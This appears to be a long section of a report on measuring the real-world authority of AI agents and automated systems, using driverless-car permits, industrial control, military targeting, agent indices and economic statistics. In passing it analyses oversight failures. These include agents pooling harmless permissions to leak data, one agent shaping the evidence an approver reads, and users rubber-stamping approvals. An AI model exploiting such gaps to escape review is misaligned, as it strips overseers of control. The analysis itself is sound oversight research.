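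Companies sometimes use the wrong denominator when describing their own data. Akamai's report found that commerce sites received 48% of the AI bot traffic on its network, but the press release, *Commerce Becomes the Epicenter for AI Bot Attacks and Agentic Fraud* (2026), said that AI bots made up 47.9% of all commerce traffic. That can't be right, because the report's other numbers imply roughly 100 billion AI bot detections on commerce sites in the second half of 2025, while those sites had more than 17 trillion bot detections of all kinds over the year. AI bots were therefore about 1% of the bot traffic to commerce sites, and a smaller share of all traffic to them.

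Fastly's bot share is also hard to compare over time. It was 29% in the third quarter of 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Fastly report finds bot traffic now makes up nearly a third* (2025), and 49% in January 2026. Recognised AI bots made up less than 0.1% of Fastly's requests in January, so they cannot explain the 20-percentage-point rise. A change in what Fastly counted is a more likely cause.

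High figures help all these companies sell their products. Fastly calls 99% of bot traffic "unwanted", a label that covers both attacks and common automation it can't verify. It recommends its own software for dealing with this traffic. Cloudflare offers publishers a way to charge crawlers. In August 2026 its finance chief told investors that people could become a "rounding error" in web traffic (TechSpot, *Cloudflare says humans could become a "rounding error"*, 2026).

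### A million pages and one pension

The number of requests an agent sends would be a poor measure of its authority even if every company counted requests in the same way. Suppose a training crawler sends a million requests to a pension provider's public website in a day, copying every page and changing nothing. On the same day, an agent signed in as one of the provider's customers sends one request that moves her £200,000 pension to another company. The transfer would be about one in a million of the requests in the traffic figures, and it would not appear as automated if the agent worked in her own browser.

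The number of logins would not be a much better measure. Bots make 94% of login attempts, according to a Cloudflare report cited by Al in *There are now more bots than humans on the internet*. Many of these attempts presumably come from attackers trying stolen passwords, rather than from agents acting for the account holder.

Site owners could instead count actions that succeeded inside customers' accounts:

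- money transferred, and how much
- orders, bookings and cancellations
- changes to passwords, addresses or bank details
- access granted to another person or program

For each, the owner could record whether the request carried an agent's signature or token, and whether the customer confirmed the action separately, for instance with a fingerprint. Among identified agents, the share of actions without separate confirmation would approximate the unsupervised action rate. Network companies could report how many signed requests submit something instead of just fetching a page, but only the site's owner can tell whether a submission was a pension transfer or a search for opening hours.

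Some companies already count part of this, because their customers' software connects to them directly rather than through web pages. Osmonbekov reports that agents' share of requests to Alpaca, a broker whose customers can trade using their own programs, rose from single digits in late 2025 to 30% in the first quarter of 2026. That figure includes every request, so checking a stock's price counts the same as buying the stock. But a broker also records every order, so Alpaca could publish the share of orders that agents placed and the value of their trades.

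## Vehicles, robots and industrial equipment under AI control

Some AI systems steer cars, move robot arms or adjust the valves and fans of an industrial plant. Measuring this authority would require counting the machines AI can move and the hours they run without a person in control, then weighting both by the harm a wrong movement could do. A car is much more likely to kill someone than a robot vacuum cleaner that runs alone for the same number of hours.

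Nobody publishes a measure of how many vehicles, robots and industrial machines are under AI control. Driverless cars are the best documented, because regulators require permits and crash reports. Robot makers count machines without recording what controls them, and the operators of factories and power plants publish very little.

### Fixed programs, learned controllers and language models

Machines that run by themselves choose their movements in different ways:

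- Fixed automation follows rules that an engineer wrote. A welding robot repeats the same path all day, and a thermostat starts a fan at 25°C.
- A learned controller works out what to do from patterns in data. A driverless car can brake for a pedestrian in a situation that no engineer described.
- A language-model agent receives a goal in words and sends commands to a machine through a tool.

Fixed automation can do great damage, but installing more of it doesn't give AI any new decisions to make. A learned controller makes its own choices within limits that engineers set. A language-model agent can take on tasks that nobody planned for, and an MCP server can connect it to physical devices as well as to software such as a calendar. One machine can combine all three, and a count of robots would still record it as one robot. In a warehouse, for example, an agent might choose the next order,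 a trained vision system might find the box, and a fixed program might move the arm.

### Permits for cars without drivers

The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes the stages of testing that the state requires for autonomous vehicles. A company must test with a safety driver in the vehicle, then without one, before it can apply to run a commercial service. Each testing stage requires at least 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones.

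Permits also limit where the cars may go. After the DMV enlarged Waymo's permitted area in November 2025, CBS News reported that service in San Diego still needed approval from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC). A letter from CPUC (2026) shows that the commission also considers passenger safety, including how Waymo keeps unaccompanied children from riding. In AI-agent terms, the permitted area sets a car's access, and the type of permit determines whether a person must be ready to take over.

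According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, 36 companies have permits to test autonomous vehicles with a driver, down from a peak of 58, and six have received permits to test without one. The analysis gives the number of companies that currently hold commercial permits as "one or two" in one place, but names Waymo as the only holder in another. The number of permits is a poor measure of scale because one permit can cover ten cars or several thousand.

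Mileage is more informative. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, says its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, 55% of them in California. If the cars averaged 15 miles an hour, that took about 18 million hours. Americans drive more than 3 trillion miles a year, so Waymo's total is less than 0.01% of one year's driving. Fortune reported in November that the cars were giving more than half a million rides a week.

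### Why disengagement reports mislead

From 2014, California required companies to report every "disengagement", meaning any time a safety driver took control because of a technical failure or another concern. People often ranked companies by how far their cars drove between disengagements, but the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) notes that the DMV never designed the reports for this.

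Two companies testing identical software on the same streets can report different disengagement rates if they give their drivers different instructions. If one tells its drivers to take over whenever a cyclist comes close, it might report 100 disengagements in 100,000 miles. If the other tells its drivers to wait until a crash is likely, it might report 10 over the same distance, and its software would appear ten times as good even though the company was less careful.

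The reports also exclude all driving under commercial permits, so they covered less of a company's driving as it gained more authority. For the year to November 2025, they covered about 9 million test miles, nearly half of them driverless, but none of Waymo's paid passenger trips under its commercial permit.

California's DMV abolished disengagement reports in April 2026 because they "did not provide meaningful safety insights", according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*. Companies now have to report system failures that make a test driver take over, driverless cars that get stuck, traffic violations, mileage and hard braking. The proposed definition of hard braking was a loss of at least 3 metres per second of speed while decelerating at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of at least 35 miles an hour.

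These are better measures of safety, but the change makes autonomy harder to measure. Companies no longer have to report precautionary takeovers, which were also evidence of how much the cars relied on people.

### Help from a distance

A person can still help a driverless car remotely. California's rules follow the engineering body SAE International in distinguishing between remote drivers, who steer and brake from a distance, and remote assistants, who give the car information or advice. For example, an assistant might confirm that a lane is closed, and the car then finds its own way around.

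The best-known figures on remote help come from Cruise, a robotaxi company whose driverless permits the California DMV suspended in October 2023. CNBC reported the following month that Cruise's cars had received remote assistance 2% to 4% of the time, or about once every four to five miles. The percentage makes the cars sound much more independent than the mileage figure does. Neither figure shows how often a car could have continued without help.

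California now sets training and permit requirements for the remote staff who assist driverless cars, but the metrics the DMV lists do not include how often these staff help. A driverless mile therefore counts the same whether the car drove it alone or stopped for remote help. Companies could report the number of help requests per thousand miles and how many of them left the car waiting for a reply.

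### Crash reports and Waymo's safety record

Since 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has required companies to report crashes in which an automated driving system was in use within 30 seconds of the impact. Companies have to include even minor contact that causes damage. Waymo compares its own reports with police records of human drivers in the same cities:

| Outcome | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human drivers, crashes per million miles | Reduction, by Waymo's calculation |
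|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

Over the 271.3 million miles, this comes to about 180 injury crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,020.

Waymo adjusts the injury crash rate for human drivers upward because people don't report an estimated 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would be about 74%. The airbag comparison has no such adjustment and shows an 82% reduction, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the adjustment. Waymo has an interest in the result, but it publishes the list of crash reports it used so that others can check the calculation.

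Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) describes a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which Waymo names as a research partner. Over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes serious enough for a police report than human drivers. The exception was Austin, where Waymo's cars had a higher crash rate than human drivers. Waymo opened its Austin service to the public only in 2025, so the study probably covered few miles there.

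A good safety record may justify giving self-driving cars more authority, but it doesn't show how much they already have. Crash reports also leave out harm that doesn't involve a collision. In March 2026, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin. The Verge (2026) notes that such incidents rarely appear in the federal data.

### How Waymo lost the freeways

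Waymo first offered driverless freeway rides on 12 November 2025, in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix, as Insurance Journal's *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on California, Arizona Freeways in First for US* (2025) reports. On 11 November 2026, the California DMV banned its cars from the state's freeways.

Two incidents near San Francisco led California to ban Waymo's autonomous cars from state freeways. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on Route 101, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Another car tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the DMV had already imposed corrective measures, but Waymo's cars kept driving into construction zones.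 Waymo replied that nobody was hurt at the construction site and that the cars hit nothing.

The ban covers both Waymo's commercial permit and its driverless testing permit, so the company can't test empty cars on freeways either (*DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026)). Waymo then stopped freeway driving in its other freeway markets, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the DMV has no authority (Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The California halt to freeway rides was the company's second in the state that year, according to Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

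The usual measures barely reflect this loss of authority. Waymo still holds the same permits, and its total mileage can keep growing on city streets. Incidents without a collision don't affect its crash rate, and its comparison with human drivers uses a benchmark that excludes freeways. Counting the cars allowed on each type of road would have shown the change immediately, because the number allowed on California's freeways without a driver fell to zero.

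The DMV can also limit a company's operations by speed, weather or fleet size. Local emergency officials can close an area to driverless cars, and the company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave. A record of these restrictions would show what each company is allowed to do on a given day.

### What the count of five million robots omits

The standard figures for factory robots come from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry body. Its *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* reports a record 5 million industrial robots operating in factories in 2025, up 9% in a year. Factories installed more than 600,000 that year, 59% of them in China, and the IFR expects installations to reach 806,000 in 2029.

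The 5 million figure is an estimate. *World Robotics 2025* (Müller, 2025) explains that, for every country except Japan, the IFR adds up the last 12 years of installations and assumes that robots leave service after that. A study from 2000 suggested an average life closer to 15 years, while some cheap recent models may last less than five.

For measuring AI, the definition of an industrial robot is a bigger problem than the arithmetic behind the headline count. An industrial robot is a reprogrammable mechanical arm or similar device that can move along at least three axes and follows a task program, whether or not any of its software learned from data. A robot that has painted car doors the same way for ten years counts the same as one that decides how to grip each new object. IFR's *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* describes robots that use AI to work independently as increasingly common,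 but the headline count doesn't list them separately.

The count also leaves out many machines that AI can move. Delivery robots and most other mobile robots belong to a separate category, service robots. According to IFR, suppliers shipped almost 250,000 service robots for professional use in 2025, 24% more than the year before. A wheeled robot with an arm appears in both categories, once for the arm and once for the base. Neither category includes cars, pumps or cooling systems. The figures also don't show how many hours each robot works or whether people stand within its reach.

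### Advice and direct control in industrial plants

In industry, AI can either advise an operator or change the equipment's settings itself. Google has used the same kind of system both ways to cool its data centres. In 2016, an AI from its DeepMind laboratory recommended settings, and operators checked and entered them. Two years later, the system was entering them itself, as Google and DeepMind explained in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (2018).

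Every five minutes, the system read thousands of sensors and predicted how different combinations of settings would affect energy use. It chose the best combination within its safety limits and sent it to the data centre, where local software checked the instructions before carrying them out. Operators could take back control at any time.

A five-minute cycle allows 288 decisions a day. The later system made changes without a person's prior approval, which the earlier system had required for each one. Google reported average energy savings of around 30%, but a system that only gives advice can also save energy, so the savings can't be used to tell whether a person or the AI was controlling the equipment.

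In 2022 an AI from the Japanese company Yokogawa directly controlled part of a chemical plant for 35 days, adjusting valves that operators had previously set by hand. The plant's owner adopted it permanently the following year. These examples show that AI controls some industrial equipment without approval for each change, but no public register shows how many other such systems exist.

Official guidance is cautious about such uses. The US cybersecurity agency CISA and partners in six other countries wrote *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which covers the systems that monitor and control physical equipment. Some local controllers already run small trained models that balance loads or keep a process in a safe state. Language models typically run on the business network and use data from the plant.

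The agencies advise plants to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, partly because problems can grow before operators notice them. They write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". This guidance is voluntary, so it doesn't show what plants actually do.

Counting would be easier if plants followed the advice to keep an inventory of their AI components and to log AI decisions under a separate identity from ordinary machines and users. A plant that did so could calculate what share of its equipment changes AI made without an operator's agreement, much as a futures exchange calculates the automated share of trading. It would still have to weigh the changes by consequence, because a wrong fan speed wastes electricity, while a wrong valve setting can release a toxic gas.

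### Military targeting, where a person always approves

Maven, a US military system from the software company Palantir, analyses intelligence and proposes targets, and a person decides whether to attack. Its unsupervised action rate is therefore 0%, and a formal count would show no delegation, even though advice can carry great authority if nobody has time to question it.

Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026. That averages about one target every 86 seconds, but each decision may have taken longer, because several teams could work at once and commanders may have approved some targets before the war. For example, if 40 teams had worked around the clock, each could have spent nearly an hour on each of its targets.

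Staff numbers are as important as the number of strikes. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes a US Army corps that aimed to make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour with Maven's help. The corps found that about 20 people could do work that had taken more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If 20 people split 1,000 decisions an hour evenly, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time.

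Time per decision is a better measure of human review than formal approval because it limits how much checking a person could have done. An officer who approves a target in ten seconds cannot have compared new satellite images with old ones. But more time helps only if the officer has something to check the proposal against. An officer who spends an hour on an out-of-date file may still not learn that a military building has become a school. A high approval rate could mean either good proposals or careless review, as with the command prompts that Claude Code's users nearly always accept.

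One of the 2026 strikes hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children, and the role of AI in it is disputed. Newsweek cites press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, too much reliance on AI and warnings that were ignored. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike.

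The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. They could settle part of the dispute if they show who or what proposed the school as a target, how long each reviewer spent on it, and how old the images they saw were.

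## Scoring agents: the AI Agent Index and composite indices

Most of the measures so far count one thing, such as automated orders, tool downloads or driverless miles. But a company choosing between two agents, or a regulator deciding which to inspect, has to compare them on several features. One option is a catalogue that describes each agent field by field. Another is a composite index, which combines several indicators into a single score using chosen weights. The best-known catalogue is the AI Agent Index, which, despite its name, does not give agents an overall score.

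### Thirty agents, 45 fields each

Casper, Bailey and colleagues published the first edition, *The AI Agent Index*, in 2025. Its successor, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), covers fewer agents in more detail. Staufer and colleagues used AI research tools to find 95 candidates and kept the 30 that met three sets of criteria:

- Agency: the agent can pursue a broad goal, make at least three tool calls by itself, change things outside itself and adapt to new tasks.
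- Impact: the agent attracts at least 10,000 searches or 20,000 GitHub stars, or its developer is worth at least $1 billion or belongs to one of several industry safety groups.
- Practicality: the public can use the agent for general purposes without programming skills.

Of these 30 agents, 12 are chat applications with tools, 5 work through a web browser, and 13 are platforms on which companies build agents for office tasks. The criteria exclude agents that companies run only internally and coding-only tools such as GitHub Copilot. The information dates from 31 December 2025, before Muse and Dots existed.

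Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent, or 1,350 in total. The fields include what the agent can change, when it needs approval and how a user can stop it. Each researcher handled the same fields for every agent, and a colleague checked the entries. They relied on public documents and did not test how the agents behaved, so if a company writes on its website that its agent asks for approval before paying, the index records that it does. Developers had four weeks to correct their entries, but only 23% replied, and four of the 30 entries received substantive comments.

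### From operator to observer

The index describes autonomy with a five-level scale that Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) proposed in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. Each level is named after the user's role. The table uses the paper's example of a user who asks for help understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy.

| Level | User's role | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans the work and runs the searches. The agent suggests search terms and summarises reports on request. |
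| 2 | Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the tasks. The user can take over at any time. |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent does the work and asks which topics to explore. The user can pause it and request changes, but may be unable to take over. |
| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone until something blocks it, such as a login page, or a consequential step needs approval. |
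| 5 | Observer | The agent writes the whole report. The user can read its activity log or switch it off, but not redirect it. |

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice, separate from ability and access, so the model and its tools are the same at every level. In their example, an agent with only a calculator runs all day without supervision, which would put it at level 5 although it could change almost nothing.

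Levels 4 and 5 can be closer in practice than they look. Feng and colleagues note that an agent that needs only a simple approval to go ahead is about as risky as one that needs none. This is a realistic concern, because Claude Code's users approve 97% of its requests.

Testing an agent's autonomy level is difficult. Feng and colleagues suggest giving it a set of tasks without help, then gradually increasing human involvement until it succeeds often enough. An agent that succeeds alone is at level 5. But this makes the level depend on ability again, since an agent that never consults anyone and often fails could not reach level 5, even if its user had no way to intervene.

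Other scales use similar numbers for different things. An agent that works alone but needs approval for consequential actions is at level 4 of 5 on the Feng scale. The same agent is at A2 on the A0 to A4 scale in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*. On the scale that *Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes for financial firms, an agent is at level 3 of 5 if a person reviews its logs every day. If that person can only read the logs, the agent would be at level 5 on the Feng scale. "Level 3 autonomy" therefore means little without the name of the scale.

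### What the index found

Chat agents generally operate at levels 1 to 3 and browser agents at levels 4 to 5. Enterprise agents are at levels 1 to 2 while a company is designing them and at levels 3 to 5 once deployed. After deployment, an incoming email or a database change can start them without anyone present. HubSpot's Breeze agents, for example, require approval by default but can run at level 5 when events trigger them.

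These ranges are wide even for a single product. The entry for Claude Code, which the index classes as a chat agent, gives levels 1 to 4, from a mode that only plans to one that approves actions automatically. The index records what products allow and doesn't measure how many people have granted an agent which powers, so the entry would be the same whether 1% or 99% of users had switched on auto-approve. When Anthropic made auto mode the default for many users in August 2026, far more sessions could run with little supervision, but a range of 1 to 4 would still have been correct.

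The AI Agent Index is more informative about what developers disclose. The University of Cambridge's February 2026 announcement of the index, *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, reported that 198 of the 1,350 fields had no public information. The later version of the paper gives 227, about 17%. Most of the gaps concern safety and how agents behave towards websites and other software.

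Of 13 agents with what the researchers call frontier levels of autonomy, only four had published safety evaluations of the agent itself rather than the model inside it. The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* lists them as ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The distinction matters because a model that refuses dangerous requests in conversation may still delete the wrong files when given shell access. The developers of the other nine agents may have tested them without publishing the results, and a published evaluation doesn't mean that the agent passed.

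Rankings in the index can also change easily because the numbers are small. In the February version, browser agents had the largest share of empty safety fields, at 64%, just ahead of enterprise agents at 63%. In the later version, enterprise agents have the largest share, at 66%, and browser agents have 60%. The index covers only five browser agents, with eight safety fields each, so filling in one field changes their share by 2.5 percentage points.

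### From features to a score

Scoring an agent's authority would require numbers instead of descriptions. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's research centre, explains how to build such scores. It covers country rankings, but the main steps would be the same for agents: choose the indicators, put them on one scale, weight them and combine them.

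The choice of indicators depends on what the score should measure. *MI9* (2025) proposes an "Agency-Risk Index" that rates agents from 0 to 3 on criteria including whether they need approval and how well they plan. The planning criterion measures ability, so an agent that plans well would earn points even if it had no access to anything. A score of authority could instead use reach, the share of actions taken without supervision, and consequence. For consequence, it could use existing ratings such as Anthropic's risk scores or the O*NET ratings of how much is at stake in an occupation.

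Adding indicators can distort a composite score. The numbers of tools, permissions and connected accounts all measure reach. If a score averages these three equally with the unsupervised share and consequence, reach makes up 60% of the total weight.

A composite index also needs enough data. The European Commission's *Your 10-Step Pocket Guide to Composite Indicators & Scoreboards* recommends having data for at least 65% of cases on each indicator. The safety fields in the AI Agent Index are only 44% complete, and the unsupervised share would be harder to fill in because it depends on records that companies rarely publish. Someone building an index might then use data that are easy to find, such as lists of tools, and produce a score that mostly measures documentation.

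Putting indicators on one scale looks like a technicality, but it can decide the result. Suppose three agents can reach 10, 100 and 10,000 systems. A common method, called min-max, sets the lowest value at 0 and the highest at 10, and places the rest in proportion:

score = 10 × (value − lowest) ÷ (highest − lowest)

The middle agent then gets 0.1. It gets 5 if the builder ranks the agents instead, and 3.3 if she takes logarithms first, so that each tenfold increase counts equally.

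Min-max scaling also makes growth hard to track. If a fourth agent is added that can reach 100,000 systems, the score of the agent that can reach 10,000 drops from 10 to 1.0, although it can reach as many systems as before. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025), which proposes an index of AI ability, avoids this by publishing the top and bottom of each scale and keeping them fixed for a set period.

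According to the OECD, weights are essentially value judgements, including equal weights. One way to set them is to give each expert in a group 100 points to divide among the indicators. Security managers might put most of their points on reach, while people who have watched an agent wipe a database might put most of theirs on consequence. Averaging their answers would produce precise weights but wouldn't settle the disagreement.

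### Two agents that change places

Suppose a company has scored two agents out of 10. Agent A can reach nearly everything and do great damage, but a person approves almost all its actions. Agent B has moderate reach and mostly takes minor actions, almost always unsupervised.

| | Reach | Unsupervised share | Consequence | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 9 | 1 | 8 | 6.0 | 4.2 |
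| Agent B | 5 | 9 | 2 | 5.3 | 4.5 |

The arithmetic mean adds the three scores and divides by three, which ranks A first. The geometric mean multiplies the scores and takes the cube root, which ranks B first because its product (5 × 9 × 2 = 90) is larger than A's (9 × 1 × 8 = 72).

The arithmetic mean assumes that a point on one indicator always makes up for a point lost on another. A's wide reach and dangerous powers therefore outweigh its close supervision. This makes sense if one thinks approval is a weak safeguard that people could remove at any time, because A would still have its access.

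The geometric mean assumes that the indicators multiply each other's effect, so a very low score on one pulls down the total. This makes sense if an agent that can do nothing without approval holds little authority, whatever it can reach. The military system Maven, whose proposals always need a person's approval, has an unsupervised share of zero and would therefore score zero overall, even if its reviewers had almost no time to check them.

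The geometric mean is also sensitive to errors in low scores. If A's unsupervised share were 2 instead of 1, its geometric mean would rise to 5.2, overtaking B's, while its arithmetic mean would rise only to 6.3. The company would need to know quite accurately how often people really check A's actions, which is one of the hardest things to measure.

Changing the weights can also reverse the arithmetic ranking. If the company gives the unsupervised share 40% of the weight instead of a third and splits the rest equally, B leads by 5.7 to 5.5.

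Another option is to use only the highest score, on the view that one severe problem is enough to make an agent high-risk. *SoK* (2025) proposes this for single actions, taking the risk as the highest of three ratings: how confidential the data are, how hard the action is to reverse and how far its effects could spread. Applied to whole agents, the rule would give both A and B a 9, so the company still couldn't tell which is riskier.

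None of these methods shows which of an agent's actions are unsupervised. Suppose A takes 100 actions a day, of which ten go unreviewed and ten delete customer data. If these are the same ten actions, A deletes customer data ten times a day without review. If a person approves every deletion and the unreviewed actions are file searches, A makes no unreviewed deletions. A's three scores would be identical in both cases. Counting unsupervised deletions directly would distinguish the two cases and require no weights.

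### Harmless permissions that combine

Even accurate scores for individual agents can leave out what several agents could do together. Suppose one agent can open customers' medical files but cannot send anything outside the company, and another can email anyone but cannot open the files. Each looks fairly safe on its own. But if both can use the same folder, the first can save a copy of a file there and the second can email it to a stranger. Averaging their scores would not reveal this danger, because it comes from the folder they share.

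An agent that can approve another agent's access poses a further risk, because other agents may be able to influence its decisions. In a hypothetical company described by Parisel, one agent requests the release of a resource and another decides whether to approve it. The requesting agent cannot approve anything, but it writes the evidence that the deciding agent reads, so it may be able to obtain approval anyway.

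Parisel's method begins by measuring how widely an agent's permissions are spread across the company. For any two resources, the basic distance is

2^−(2D + 1)

where D is the depth, in the organisation chart, of the smallest unit that contains both. The distance is 1/2 if the resources have only the company as a whole in common, 1/8 if they share a top-level division, and 1/32 if they share a department within it. Parisel multiplies this by up to 2 for sensitive resources.

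In the example, no agent's permissions may span a distance of more than 0.5. The requesting agent's own permissions span 0.05 and the deciding agent's span 0.22. Adding the permissions of every agent that the requesting agent can strongly influence raises its span only to 0.22, so both agents pass. Only a separate test, which looks for agents that can influence the one controlling their access, reveals the problem.

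A computer can run such tests quickly. With 50 agents holding 20 permissions each, it would have to compare at most 980,000 pairs of actions. It is harder to draw up an accurate map of the company's resources, including who can approve what, and keep it current. The distance also doesn't measure how serious an action's consequences are, because reading a file and deleting it count as the same place on the map.

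### Counting outcomes

*AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) measures an agent's authority by what it can bring about, by any route, instead of scoring its features. The paper lists 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the project or reading a file of credentials. For each one, it identifies the smallest group that could make it happen, drawn from the agent, its user and, in some settings, an automated reviewer.

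They did this for 13 configurations of three coding agents. An agent earns 1 point for each outcome it can achieve alone, half a point if one other participant has to take part, and a third if two do. Its score is the average over all 599 outcomes. The results for OpenAI's Codex were:

| Codex setting | Outcomes possible | Agent can achieve alone | Agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| User approves | 597 | 318 | 0.76 |
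| Automated reviewer approves | 597 | 318 | 0.76 |
| Full Access | 599 | 599 | 1.00 |

Full Access barely changes which outcomes are possible, but it raises the share that the agent can achieve alone from 53% to 100%. The settings of Google's Gemini CLI differ in the same way. It can achieve 552 outcomes in both its default mode and its most permissive one, but the user has to confirm 473 of them in the default mode and only seven in the most permissive one.

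The method shows who can act without whom better than a list of permissions does. Its scores still depend on which outcomes are chosen, and it weights them all equally. The agent's score would also stay at 0.76 if another AI model replaced the person who reviews its requests. Like the AI Agent Index, the method describes settings but not how many people use them. OpenAI could fill that gap by publishing the share of Codex sessions run under each setting.

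### One score or a table?

According to the OECD, supporters of composite indices argue that a single number can capture something real and attracts attention from the media and policymakers. Opponents would stop at a good set of indicators, without combining them into one number, because they consider the weights arbitrary. The OECD takes no side, but warns that a composite can hide serious failings in one area.

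For now, the opponents of composite indices have the better case on agents' authority. Small changes in method reverse the ranking of agents A and B, and no evidence yet shows which method best predicts harm. Readers also can't tell from the totals of 6.0 and 5.3 that the two agents need different remedies. A's owner could remove access that A does not need, while B's owner might start reviewing a sample of its actions.

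A single score would also encourage companies to lower it with as little effort as possible. Under the geometric mean, halving A's unsupervised share from 1 to 0.5 cuts its score from 4.2 to 3.3, a bigger drop than reducing its reach from 9 to 5 would produce. The company could halve the share by adding approval prompts that employees click through without reading.

Reading a table takes time, and a regulator with 2,000 agents to supervise and time to inspect 20 needs a way to rank them. A composite can provide this ranking if the regulator calculates it under several sets of weights and with both kinds of mean. Agents that rank near the top every time are sensible ones to inspect. For agents whose rank changes, like A and B, an inspector can look at the separate figures.

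Some combinations are too dangerous to judge by an average alone. *AgentAudit* (2026) proposes a trust score out of 100 that adds up ten weighted scores but caps the total at 30 if an agent does very badly on security or on either of two other critical measures. It also publishes all ten scores. A regulator could apply a similar rule to authority and inspect any agent that can delete customer records or move large sums without approval, whatever its total score.

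## What economic statistics record of AI agents

Economists usually use gross domestic product (GDP), productivity and business surveys to judge how far a technology has spread. These statistics cover the whole economy, unlike counts of tool calls or pull requests. But statisticians designed them to measure output, not who or what makes the decisions behind it.

### What GDP counts

GDP is the value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a given period. It doesn't separately count what businesses buy from each other and use up, such as a baker's flour, because the price of the final product already includes it. Statisticians can calculate GDP by adding up each business's value added (its sales minus the inputs it bought) or by adding up final spending (consumption, investment, government spending and exports, minus imports). In principle both methods give the same total.

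Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2025), in *Concepts and Challenges of Measuring Production of Artificial Intelligence*, apply these rules to AI software. All three work at the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which calculates US GDP. Under the same rules, an agent can enter GDP in several ways:

- A household's subscription to an agent counts as consumer spending.
- A company's short subscription is an input, like electricity, so it adds nothing beyond the price of what the company sells.
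- Software that a company buys or builds for long-term use counts as investment, and so do data centres and the servers inside them.
- If an agent helps a company produce more, real GDP rises, but nothing in the accounts attributes the increase to the agent.

In one of Highfill and colleagues' examples, a software company pays $25 to use an AI code generator for three months and sells the resulting program for $100. This adds $100 to GDP, not $125. The accounts credit $25 of the value added to the AI provider and $75 to the software company. The value of any time the code generator saved is part of the software company's profit and can't be separated out in the accounts.

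### A $20 agent with power over $600

Suppose a shop sells $1,000 of goods to households each month and pays its suppliers $600. An employee approves every refund and every change to a supplier's bank details. The shop then buys a $20 agent and lets it issue refunds and change bank details without approval. Sales and prices stay the same.

| Value added | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | $600 | $600 |
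| Shop | $400 | $380 |
| Maker of the agent | $0 | $20 |
| GDP | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The agent can now decide where $600 a month of supplier payments goes and can refund any sale, but GDP has not changed. If the shop covers the $20 by cutting the employee's hours, $20 of income moves from wages to the agent's maker, and total income is still $1,000.

If the employee used the freed time to serve more customers and sales rose to $1,100, GDP would rise by the extra $100, minus any part of it the shop spent on imports. If the agent's maker were abroad, the $20 would be an import and GDP would fall to $980. Neither change would reflect how much the agent is allowed to do, because a read-only version at the same price would produce the same figures.

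### What the Census Bureau asks businesses

The main official measure of AI use in the United States is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which goes to about 200,000 businesses every two weeks. In the survey, 17.3% of businesses used AI in early November 2025 and 24.6% did in the two weeks to 4 October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged the latest six surveys and found that 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 23.3% of those with one to four.

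The wording of the question has a large effect on the measured rate of AI use. Until November 2025 the bureau asked whether a business used AI in "producing goods or services", and about 10% said yes. When it asked instead about use in any business function, the rate jumped to about 18% (Tabarrok, 2026, *AI and Employment*). A chart that joined the two series would show adoption nearly doubling in weeks.

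On 19 October 2026 the bureau changed the wording again, to comply with an executive order, and now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". Businesses may understand the new term the same way as the old one, but the next few results will need careful reading.

None of these wordings covers whether AI can act. Virtual agents appear only as examples of AI, so the statistics count chatbots and agents in the same way.

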